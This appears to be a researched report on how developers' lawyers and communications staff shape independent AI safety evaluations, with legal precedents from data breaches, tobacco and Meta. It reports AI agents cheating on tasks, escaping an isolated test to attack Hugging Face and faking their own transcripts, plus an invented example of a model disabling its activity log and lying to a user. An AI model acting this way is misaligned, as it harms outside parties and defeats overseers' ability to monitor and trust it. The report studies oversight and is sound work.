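# Independence of AI safety evaluation reports from legal and corporate review

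## Who writes AI safety evaluation reports, and who sees them before publication?

AI safety evaluation reports cover whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something seriously harmful, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks on its own initiative. The companies that develop the most capable models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), write many of these reports. Others come from outside evaluators, meaning organisations or researchers the developer does not employ. People outside the companies have little other evidence, because few of them can test a model before its release or read the logs of what it does on the company's own computers.

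The developer usually sees a report before the public does, whoever wrote it. An outside evaluator normally signs a confidentiality agreement to get access, and that agreement often gives the developer some say over the finished report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe such agreements as one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. Several co-authors work for evaluators, so they know these contracts first-hand and would benefit from better ones.

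METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is one of the best-known outside evaluators. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded the US nonprofit in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it model access and free usage, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Redwood Research is another safety nonprofit, and its researchers have worked alongside METR's inside OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building its testing team since November 2023. It tests models from several companies, some of them before release, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

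### Five kinds of report

A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model. It includes the developer's own safety test results and its short summaries of tests run by outside evaluators. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators may then publish fuller accounts once the company has reviewed them for confidentiality and accuracy.

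A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about how much risk its models pose and why. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months instead of with each new model. The report covers every model the public can use and some that only staff can use, and it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covers misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the added transparency but observes that the reports still rest largely on self-reporting.

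In June 2026 the outside evaluator METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could finish half the time, measuring length by the hours a person would need. The model cheated often. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust and printed both. Someone who controlled the report's emphasis could have led with either figure without saying anything false.

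An outside reviewer of a risk report reads the developer's argument and judges whether the evidence supports it. For a review published in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR published reviews of both versions with an appendix on how they differed. METR (2026) did much the same in May for Anthropic's section on automated research. Readers can see what changed between versions, which is unusual.

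The last kind is an investigation after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models working through long tasks on their own) were taking a hacking test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. They found a way to message one another and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote the 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist wrote the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI read and commented on a draft of the outside report, but the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report until it was public.

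### The path of one report

Anthropic's risk reports are the easiest to trace from raw results to publication because the company has published its procedure. The description below covers the procedure as written, in the version in force since July 2026.

At Anthropic, staff researchers with expertise in each danger run the assessments and write the draft. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, then check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and approve it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) lists four authors and two internal reviewers, and was published alongside a separate review by METR.

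The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report only after that. The trust is an oversight body that also has to approve the choice of outside reviewers. The board and the trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers impose the same risks anyway.

The next step is redaction, the removal or masking of information before publication. Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as possible grounds, but says the list is not exhaustive. It promises to disclose each redaction. At least 200 employees see the unredacted final text.

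Anthropic does not name lawyers, security staff or communications staff anywhere in this sequence. The grounds for redaction suggest that lawyers handle export controls and contracts, and that a security team handles details an attacker could use. But the policy does not specify who makes the redactions or who settles disagreements about them. A little more is known about OpenAI's practice, because METR noted at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report that the company's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. Companies usually justify such review as protecting trade secrets. What each department does to a draft is mostly unknown.

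### Powers over the text

A company's power over a text can range from very little to everything. Take an invented finding:

> In 14 of 200 trials the model switched off the activity log before it started its task, and in two of them it told the user that the log was still running.

A company with a right of *notice* learns in advance that a report will describe a fault and when the report will be published. The company can prepare a reply or fix the fault, but it cannot change the report's wording.

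A *comment right* lets the company see the draft and suggest changes, which the author may refuse. For example, a draft might report that a model switched off the log in 14 of 200 trials. The company might point out that the log crashed by itself in three of those trials. If the author checks and agrees, the corrected count of 11 makes the report more accurate. The company might also ask the author to add "rarely" before the number or to use a gentler verb than "switched off". An author who hopes to test the company's next model may accept such changes, though the contract doesn't require it.

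A right of *redaction* lets the company remove material from a report. It could black out "200" because the scale of its testing is a commercial secret, or "activity log" because a description of its monitoring would help an attacker, and either reason might be sincere. But without the 200, readers can't work out a rate from the sentence, even though it is still true. Something similar happened on a larger scale with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR could tell its readers about the removals. In an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose redactions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in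 OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

An *approval right* means that the author cannot publish the report, or part of it, without the company's consent. The company can use this right to influence the report without editing it. It can delay approval until the model has launched, or approve everything except a clause about the model lying to the user, in which case the author must publish the sentence without that clause or cut the whole sentence.

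A company with *full editorial control* decides a report's conclusions, emphasis, wording and publication. It might reword a finding as "The model occasionally interacted with logging tools in unexpected ways" and put it on page 140, under a heading about reliability. Developers normally have this control over their own system cards and risk reports.

A right to redact confidential information can be nearly as broad as a right to approve findings, depending on what counts as confidential. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work product the evaluator made by using those models. If the model in the invented example were still unreleased, every number in the sentence would be confidential under that definition, and a developer with a right to redact could remove them all.

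### Scope and access

Two more powers, setting the scope and granting access, apply before writing begins. The scope is the questions, dates and models that the evaluator will examine. Access covers what the evaluator may see and use, including model versions, data, staff and time.

OpenAI set the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the last week. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, earlier incidents in training, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues listed these exclusions near the front of their report. There may have been good reasons for a narrow scope, since OpenAI wanted answers quickly and its own inquiry was still running, but the limits were set by the company under investigation. The AI Security Institute says the legitimacy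 of outside evaluators depends partly on their freedom to choose which risks to test.

Readers can easily overlook how much the time evaluators get with a model limits what they can test. The institute estimates that a light automated check takes one to two weeks, including the write-up, and that a deep one with human experts can take several weeks. A company that hands over a model ten days before launch leaves no time for the deep test before release, however generous its terms on publication.

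The type of access also limits the questions an evaluator can answer. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through a programming interface, with the model's raw reasoning text included, and concluded that this could not show whether future models were learning to evade the company's internal monitoring, which would take deep access to internal systems to answer. When OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessing team and chooses which employees they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI and is not neutral, but the magazine took some of the terms from an assessor's own announcement. Even the most generous arrangement so far has limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access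 in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware and access close to that of its own risk staff, but kept customer data, model architecture and legally privileged material (confidential communications with lawyers) off limits.

A report can therefore mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate and nothing has been redacted. Suppose the 200 invented trials all used the version the company plans to sell, while its engineers work every day with a stronger version that no outsider has tested. The finding of 14 in 200 is true for the version tested, but a reader who takes it as the rate for the company's models may be badly wrong.

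The Hugging Face investigation came close to missing an important finding. OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. By the end of a second visit, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI's own check indicated held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On a third visit they received a far larger set, which raised coverage to a little over 90%, and only then did they learn that agents had successfully faked some entries in their own transcripts. A report published after the second visit could have been correct throughout but would have lacked that finding. The investigators had already warned OpenAI in their draft that they might be missing important events.

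Such warnings are the standard remedy. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. It also tells them to withhold some information themselves, such as test questions about weapons, so a gap in a published report doesn't prove that a company caused it. But authors can only warn about gaps they know of. Wijk and colleagues knew of theirs because they had traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and most of those agents were missing from their data.

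Companies' own statements leave open how much control a company can have over a report that is still called independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but a company could meet that test and still rewrite the report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further and said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI has endorsed "editorial independence", as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported. Neither phrase specifies who may redact a report or who sets its scope. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors but no undue influence on conclusions. Their proposal allows comment and rules out editorial control, but leaves unclear whether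 companies could redact or approve reports.

After OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR wrote that it had changed no conclusions and made no edits it considered problematic. But METR also cautioned readers against treating the exercise as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

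## Why do company lawyers and communications staff review safety findings?

Most of the reasons companies have for reviewing safety reports would also apply at a bank or a drug maker. A company that can block a conclusion, as OpenAI could with METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report, needs a better reason than one that only blacks out a number. A useful test is to ask what harm publication would do and what in the report would cause it. If the harm comes from one detail, such as a password or a user's name, the company can remove that detail and leave the finding intact. The company needs a much stronger argument if the harm comes from readers learning the finding itself, because the report is meant to inform them.

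### Attackers and private data

Some details in a safety finding would help an attacker. For example, an evaluator might find that a company's monitoring system skips files above a certain size, so a misbehaving agent could hide its work in a large file. The company can leave the size limit out of the report and still tell readers that the monitoring has a gap. If revealing even the gap may be too dangerous while it is open, the company has a good case for delaying that conclusion until its engineers fix the problem, as security researchers already do with flaws in ordinary software. This doesn't justify deleting the conclusion permanently, because the danger ends once the gap is fixed.

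Findings about weapons can be harder to publish safely. If a report names the one public model that gives reliable help with a dangerous pathogen, the name alone is useful to someone trying to make a weapon. The company can restrict the model before publishing the report.

When a developer redacts a description of its safeguards, readers can't easily tell whether security is the real motive, because the redaction may serve other purposes at the same time. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list several reasons why a developer might hide how its safeguards work. A leak could help people get around them and embarrass the company. It could also give a rival something valuable, since better safeguards make a model easier to release.

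Protecting personal data is the easiest reason to judge. Transcripts of real conversations can include names, addresses and medical questions, and training data can contain private material. A safety finding almost never depends on whose conversation it was, so the company can remove identifying details and keep the rest. Bucknall and colleagues add that data-protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, may prevent companies from sharing such data at all. They also mention a less respectable motive for keeping training data secret, making copyright claims harder to bring, which doesn't justify removing a safety finding.

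### Trade secrets

Trade secrets are the hardest reason to judge, because the facts that show how risky a model is may also be the facts that make it valuable. Bucknall and colleagues describe an overlap between the information a developer wants to keep private and the information an evaluator needs. The overlap is large, and wherever it occurs, either the developer or the evaluator has to give way. It can include the training data, the model's internal design, the training methods and the exact version under test.

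Evaluators may need to see a model's training data to interpret their findings. Researchers testing GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, showed that it could draw a unicorn by writing code in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the drawing looks less impressive if the training data contained many TikZ drawings of animals, and a public collection of them exists online. Similarly, an evaluator who finds that a model can plan a cyberattack may not know whether the model worked out the plan, which suggests that it could plan others, or copied it from its training data. The developer could settle the question by sharing the data, but the data was expensive to assemble and would be valuable to rivals.

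The conflict continues after an evaluator gets access, because the evaluator then has to write a report. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters in October 2026 that the overlap between valuable intellectual property and evidence about risk can lead to arguments and redactions. One example is how much AI speeds up a company's own research. An outsider needs that figure to judge whether models may soon improve faster than anyone can check them, and a competitor would want it to plan its budget. METR's heavily redacted assessment at Anthropic dealt with this question.

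Companies can often protect a secret without changing the safety finding. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary code, which lets outsiders check that the evaluator and the customers used the same model without revealing anything else. Companies can also report a range instead of an exact figure, or release evidence later, once it is less sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a method worth hiding now may be ordinary in two years.

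A trade secret could justify removing a conclusion only if the conclusion is itself the secret. For example, an evaluator might learn of an unannounced method that lets a model keep learning while customers use it, and conclude that the safety tests reveal little about how the model will behave after a month. Nobody can explain that risk fully without revealing the method. But the evaluator could still warn that the model's behaviour may change after testing without saying why, so the company would have a weak case for removing the warning, even though it could fairly ask to remove the explanation.

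Reuters also reported a separate worry that evaluators working inside one company could carry what they learn to a rival. People in the talks discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. Those measures address the worry directly, and neither requires giving the company a say over the text of the evaluators' report.

### False statements, investors and reputation

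A company is legally responsible for what it publishes. If its system card claims that a model refuses every request for help with nerve agents, and the tests covered forty requests, a customer or regulator may call the claim false, and some recent AI statutes penalise false statements about risk. A lawyer who questions the word "every" is therefore helping readers too. Liability justifies correcting or cutting a claim that the evidence doesn't support, but not cutting one that it does. Deleting a bad result can also make a reassuring sentence beside it misleading. Liability is a weaker reason for a company to review an outside evaluator's report, because the evaluator is making the statements.

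Investors may also sue under securities law. Reuters described AI companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings. Under US rules, a company that sells shares can be liable for a materially false statement, or for a true one that misleads by omitting something important. Its lawyers will therefore want a risk report to match what the company tells investors. They may also want to control the publication date, so that no investor learns of a serious finding before the others. Neither aim requires deleting a finding, and a deletion may create the kind of half-truth the law forbids. There is little public evidence of how AI companies' securities lawyers handle safety reports.

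Communications staff mostly care about how a finding will look. They can improve a report by asking the author to explain a word such as "scheming", which researchers use in a narrower sense than newspapers do. But embarrassment does not justify removing details or conclusions. Embarrassing findings are often the ones the public most needs, and a company that thinks a report is unfair can publish a reply.

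### Lawsuits and legal privilege

A safety report can also become evidence in a lawsuit. If someone sues an AI company over harm that a model did, the plaintiff's lawyers will look for a document showing that the company knew of the danger. Plaintiffs suing Meta over harm to young users have used the company's own research this way. Courts need true findings even when they hurt the company, so fear of litigation is not a good reason to remove one. But lawyers seldom have to remove findings, because they can use two legal protections to arrange a study beforehand so that its findings are hard for outsiders to obtain.

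In a US civil lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, in a stage called discovery. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications between a lawyer and a client made to get or give legal advice, even if the other side needs them. Work-product protection exempts documents that a party or its representatives prepared because they expected litigation. The other side can sometimes still get these documents if it shows a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to get the equivalent, but the judge must shield the lawyer's opinions and theories.

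The leading case on attorney-client privilege for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win government business. The company's chief lawyer sent managers abroad a confidential questionnaire and, with outside lawyers, interviewed them and about 33 other officers and employees. Upjohn reported the payments to the authorities, and the Internal Revenue Service then demanded the answers and the interview notes. A lower court had limited the privilege to the senior people who act on a lawyer's advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior and middle-level employees often have the facts a lawyer needs. It ruled that the employees' answers were privileged.

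The justices also ruled that the privilege covers communications but not the facts in them. Nobody can force an employee to reveal what she wrote to the lawyer, but she can't refuse to say what she knows just because she also told the lawyer. The tax service was free to question the same employees and had already interviewed about 25 of them. In the invented example, a model switched off its activity log in 14 of 200 trials. If a researcher describes this finding in a confidential memo asking the company's lawyer for advice, the memo is probably privileged. The trial records and the researcher's knowledge of them generally are not.

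Litigants sometimes expect too much of this rule about facts. In *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025), the law firm McGuireWoods gives the example of a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who, in its view, was misled by the rule when she asked for the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. The rule helps the public even less, because an ordinary reader cannot summon witnesses as a tax inspector can, or demand records as a plaintiff can.

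A company can extend these protections to a technical study by having a lawyer commission it, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Under long-standing case law, the privilege can cover a consultant whom a lawyer hires to help give legal advice, such as an accountant who explains a client's books. So the company hires a law firm, which hires the testers under a contract stating that they work at the lawyer's direction. The testers send their results to the lawyer, who shares them with as few people as possible, and the company pays from its legal budget. If a plaintiff later asks for the study, the company claims both protections.

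The company must also keep the study from outsiders, because showing a privileged document to a third party can end the privilege. That may be one reason Anthropic kept legally privileged material from the METR staff working inside the company.

### Two rulings on data breaches

Courts don't always accept the arrangement. The best-documented examples come from data breaches, where a company also calls in technical specialists to find out what went wrong and expects to be sued over what they find.

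Capital One, a US bank, discovered on 19 July 2019 that an intruder had accessed the data of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. It hired a law firm the next day, and on 24 July the firm engaged Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate and report to the lawyers. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits and asked for Mandiant's report. On 26 May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered the bank to hand it over, and on 25 June a district judge upheld the order.

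Capital One couldn't show that it would have received a substantially different report on its data breach without the prospect of litigation, as work-product protection required. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020), the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services, and at first it paid from a fund for "business critical" expenses. It also gave the report to its board, financial regulators, its outside auditor and about 50 employees outside the legal department. Sharing the report did not necessarily forfeit the protection, according to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*, but the magistrate judge took it as a sign that the bank wanted the report mainly for business and regulatory reasons. The district judge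 ruled only on work-product protection, according to Privacy World's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* (2020), and left open whether attorney-client privilege could cover such a report.

Clark Hill, itself a law firm, lost on both protections seven months later. Guo Wengui, a former client, had sued the firm because his confidential information became public after a cyberattack in September 2017. Clark Hill refused to hand over a report by the consultants Duff & Phelps, whom its outside lawyers had hired. It argued that it had run two investigations, one by its usual security vendor for business reasons and one by Duff & Phelps only for the lawyers. In 2015 a court had accepted a similar argument from the retailer Target, which had handed over the results of its ordinary investigation.

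In *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (2021), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the Duff & Phelps report privately and rejected the argument. He wrote that Clark Hill had "papered the arrangement using its attorneys" and found no evidence that the usual vendor had ever produced findings. Clark Hill had said, in written answers to Guo's questions, that it understood the attack solely through its outside lawyers and their consultants. The report also included pages of advice on tightening security, and the firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

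A judge who followed these rulings would probably treat the tests that an AI developer runs on every new model as ordinary business, even if lawyers were in charge of them. Schwarcz and colleagues describe a closely similar case, in which the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to shield technology audits from the two years before its 2015 data breach. A court refused because the company carried out such audits regularly. A one-off study after an incident would have a better chance of protection, particularly if the company ran an ordinary investigation alongside it. But these are trial judges' rulings about stolen data, and courts differ in how they apply the legal tests.

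A company can lose this argument in court and still keep most of its studies from the public. To get a study, somebody has to sue, reach discovery, learn that the study exists and persuade a judge to order its production. Schwarcz and colleagues note that the vast majority of cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit and that few of the lawsuits reach discovery. Even when a judge orders production, the study goes to the plaintiffs, who may not be free to publish it.

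### What lawyers asked investigators to leave unwritten

Schwarcz and colleagues studied how the fight over confidentiality affects investigations. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 video interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They found lawyers through insurers' lists of approved law firms for cyber claims, public rankings and recommendations. They didn't record the interviews because recording made people uncomfortable, but at least two of the three authors attended each one and one took notes. Afterwards they sent participants a summary and asked whether anything seemed wrong. They acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also didn't speak to companies' in-house general counsel.

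None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Several lawyers blamed the Capital One ruling. One said they had commissioned written reports in about 75% of cases before the ruling and that at most 25% of cases had one afterwards. Another explained that plaintiffs fight hard to get a report, so it is much easier to tell them "I'm sorry, we don't have one".

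Lawyers who did want a report influenced what it said. One gave investigators guidelines such as "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who objected to a statement that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers wanted no written recommendations at all, because if a company followed three out of nine and then suffered another breach, plaintiffs would have a list of what it had neglected.

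Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's security had been good, and one said that some findings are so bad that "you don't want to reduce that to writing". The surviving reports therefore give too favourable a picture of how breaches happen. The lack of reports also hurt the companies, whose IT staff had no document to show managers when they asked for money. Investigators complained that lawyers garbled technical advice when passing it on.

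Breach investigators had reason to go along with the lawyers. Law firms that handle many breaches decide who gets the next job, and one investigator described the lawyer as the most important client. AI evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate, for access to the next model if not for money. But evaluators such as METR expect to publish, which breach investigators seldom do. There seems to be no comparable set of interviews with AI companies' lawyers, so outsiders don't know how often those lawyers discourage safety staff from writing something down, or how many safety studies they commission.

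### The case for legal review

Lawyers have a serious argument for reviewing findings, and part of it comes from the same interviews. Early conclusions are often wrong. In one breach, the chief executive immediately concluded that the attackers had come in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the breach was older. In another case, a preliminary report accused the company of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", a broad claim for a technical investigator to make. Lawyers also complained that security firms exaggerate dangers to sell more services.

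AI safety evaluators can misread evidence, and a lawyer who asks what supports a sentence may improve it. The right to comment is enough for this purpose, because authors who have made a mistake will usually want to correct it. A company that also demands the right to approve the report needs another reason.

The broader argument for legal protection is that companies will investigate less, or write less down, without it. In the Upjohn case, the government argued that the risk of liability would send companies to their lawyers anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the depth and quality of their investigations would suffer. It also repeated a warning from 1947 that, without protection for lawyers' files, much of what lawyers put in writing "would remain unwritten".

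Capital One made a similar argument about Mandiant. The bank told the court that if companies lose legal protection by hiring a specialist in advance, they will plan less or bring in an unfamiliar firm after a breach. The judge replied that companies could use different vendors, contracts or teams. The day after the ruling, Sullivan & Cromwell suggested that companies also consider whether they needed a report at all.

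In interviews, Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers who lost confidence in legal privilege had less written down when investigating incidents. They found little sign of this effect in routine testing. Most interviewees thought companies kept testing their defences, even though courts rarely protect the results, because the value of the tests outweighed the legal risk. Some lawyers did tone the results down. One removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language", and another told a security firm to leave a damning assessment in draft. If AI companies behave the same way, they will keep testing their models with or without privilege, though the results may be worded less frankly. The argument for privilege is therefore strongest for investigations after an incident.

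Schwarcz and colleagues propose that lawmakers protect the candid analysis a company writes while responding to a breach, whether or not a lawyer took part. The company could share this analysis with insurers and regulators without losing the protection. In exchange, it would have to disclose standard facts about the attack. Schwarcz and colleagues reject similar protection for tests done before a breach because it would make it harder for plaintiffs and regulators to find out whether the company had taken reasonable care.

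They also see a weakness in relying on companies to report the facts. A company that gathers the evidence also chooses what to gather, and nobody can recover records it didn't keep. The more ambitious version of their proposal would have independent providers or automatic tools preserve the evidence separately from the company's response.

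## Have companies changed or held back their own researchers' findings?

Internal papers read by outside researchers record how cigarette makers kept their own scientists' findings from the public. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that a company's lawyers changed the result of a safety evaluation of an advanced AI model. Cases at Meta, OpenAI, Google and a US government agency are disputed, and each only partly resembles such an evaluation.

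### Tobacco

In July 1995 the medical journal *JAMA* published studies of internal documents from Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker owned by British American Tobacco. *Lawyer control of internal scientific research to protect against products liability lawsuits* (Hanauer, Bero and colleagues, 1995) examined how the company's lawyers responded to the threat of lawsuits from smokers. A companion paper, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), examined the lawyers' role in choosing which scientific projects the industry supported. Its documents came from an anonymous source, Congress and the private files of a former British American Tobacco officer.

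Tobacco companies' lawyers took control long before anyone wrote a report. Taylor's *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform* describes a Committee of Counsel made up of the companies' top in-house lawyers. From 1964, with help from outside law firms, they took over the search for supposedly independent scientists and doctors who would do research and testify in Congress and in court. A federal judge later concluded that this was an effort to abuse attorney-client privilege. Taylor writes that the lawyers eventually controlled even what the chief executives knew.

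Lawyers also worried about what employees said. In 1970 David Hardy, of the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, wrote to Brown & Williamson's general counsel about litigation risks. He warned of the harm that could come from comments suggesting that company staff believed smoking was an established health hazard.

According to Guardino, companies often did no safety research on their products, or did it and kept the results from doctors and the public. Guardino later searched the industry's documents and court records to find out what role lawyers played. Lawyers have little need to edit a study if they can stop it or teach scientists which conclusions will cause trouble in court.

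The comparison with AI is loose because the cigarette companies were defending a product that had been on sale for generations, and their lawyers worked together through an industry-wide committee. No similar committee among AI developers is publicly known.

### Meta's research on young users

In September 2025 six current and former Meta researchers complained to Congress and federal regulators, submitting sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. They said that Meta had tightened its control over research after 2021, when former product manager Frances Haugen leaked internal material about harm to teenagers. From then on, they alleged, lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on sensitive subjects.

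The most detailed account comes from Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024 and led safety research on its virtual-reality headsets. In Sattizahn (2025), *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, he told a Senate subcommittee that researchers in sensitive areas had to share their plans, data and reports with an assigned legal partner, who had to approve them at every stage. He alleged that Meta halted studies it considered too risky and had outside contractors hold reports of user harm so that it could claim not to know about them. He also alleged that Meta softened or removed findings and destroyed recordings and notes.

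In one of Sattizahn's examples, 44% of headset users surveyed said they had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks, and women reported worse psychological effects than men. Sattizahn said Meta told him to describe the harm in his reports as industry-wide and not single out Meta, although his data pointed to Meta specifically. Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from his later research. He recalled objecting to a company lawyer, who answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it" (Sattizahn, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*).

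Removing the questions may have mattered more than editing the report. A reader with both the data and the report could spot the changed wording, but the data could not include answers to questions the researchers never asked.

A Meta spokesperson called the allegations "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents, according to Fox News, and said the company had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects including youth safety and well-being in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. Meta also denied that lawyers could approve or reject projects and said they never edited results. Sattizahn called that denial false and said lawyers had edited the results in nearly every report he published at Meta after the Haugen leak. He also said that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of the 180 studies under the restrictions they were complaining about.

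Sattizahn also alleged that Meta had erased evidence of sexual harm to children. A Meta spokesperson replied that privacy law requires the company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn said the researchers had not interviewed the child or recorded anything that could identify the child, and that the mother had consented to the interview.

Some of the advice was much milder than deletion. Internal documents described in *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) advised researchers to "be mindful" of how they framed studies and to avoid terms such as "illegal". A lawyer could reasonably say that a survey researcher isn't qualified to decide what is illegal, but that doesn't justify removing a question about psychological harm.

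### The court rulings on Meta's lawyers

Some of the advice from Meta's lawyers came before a judge in a separate case, which the District of Columbia brought against Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents and later demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. The documents were messages between Meta researchers, written between November 2022 and July 2023, that described the advice. Meta did not dispute their accuracy.

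Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia summarised the messages in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* of 23 October 2025. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. A third concerned the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits against Meta. The fourth concerned legal advice about a presentation that researchers planned to give executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

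Williams assumed for the sake of argument that the messages were privileged but still ordered Meta to produce them, under an exception that removes the privilege from communications that further a crime, a fraud or similarly serious misconduct. She wrote that Meta's lawyers had "explicitly advised" researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research, among other things, specifically to limit the company's potential liability. At the time, Meta was already facing related lawsuits over young users' mental health.

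She found only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds, to believe that Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to engage in a crime, fraud or misconduct. She said that whether it had actually done so was not before her. Meta told Bloomberg Law (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025) that the discussions with its lawyers were routine and appropriate and that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed."

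Williams also rejected the District's argument that Meta had given up its privilege through public statements such as an October 2021 interview, in which its then head of global affairs denied that the company commissioned research and then brushed it under the carpet. The executive had not disclosed any legal advice, Williams found, and had not spoken to gain an advantage in court. Under that reasoning, a company can publicly deny burying research and still keep its lawyers' advice about the research secret.

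A federal judge and a state judge in California reached the opposite result on the same four documents in January 2026. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), written by the Chamber and NetChoice in support of Meta, summarises and quotes both rulings. Field's *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026) separately reports the federal judge's conclusion. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had refused to consider, and found no irreversible change to the evidence because "the pre- and post-advice versions exist." The state judge ruled that advice on the direction of future research, how to describe its findings and whether to publish them remains privileged, provided nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

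The Californian judges therefore did not find that lawyers had left the research alone. The federal judge's reasoning requires an earlier version to compare with the later one. A plaintiff in that case can ask for both, but a member of the public who reads the later version usually doesn't know the earlier one exists.

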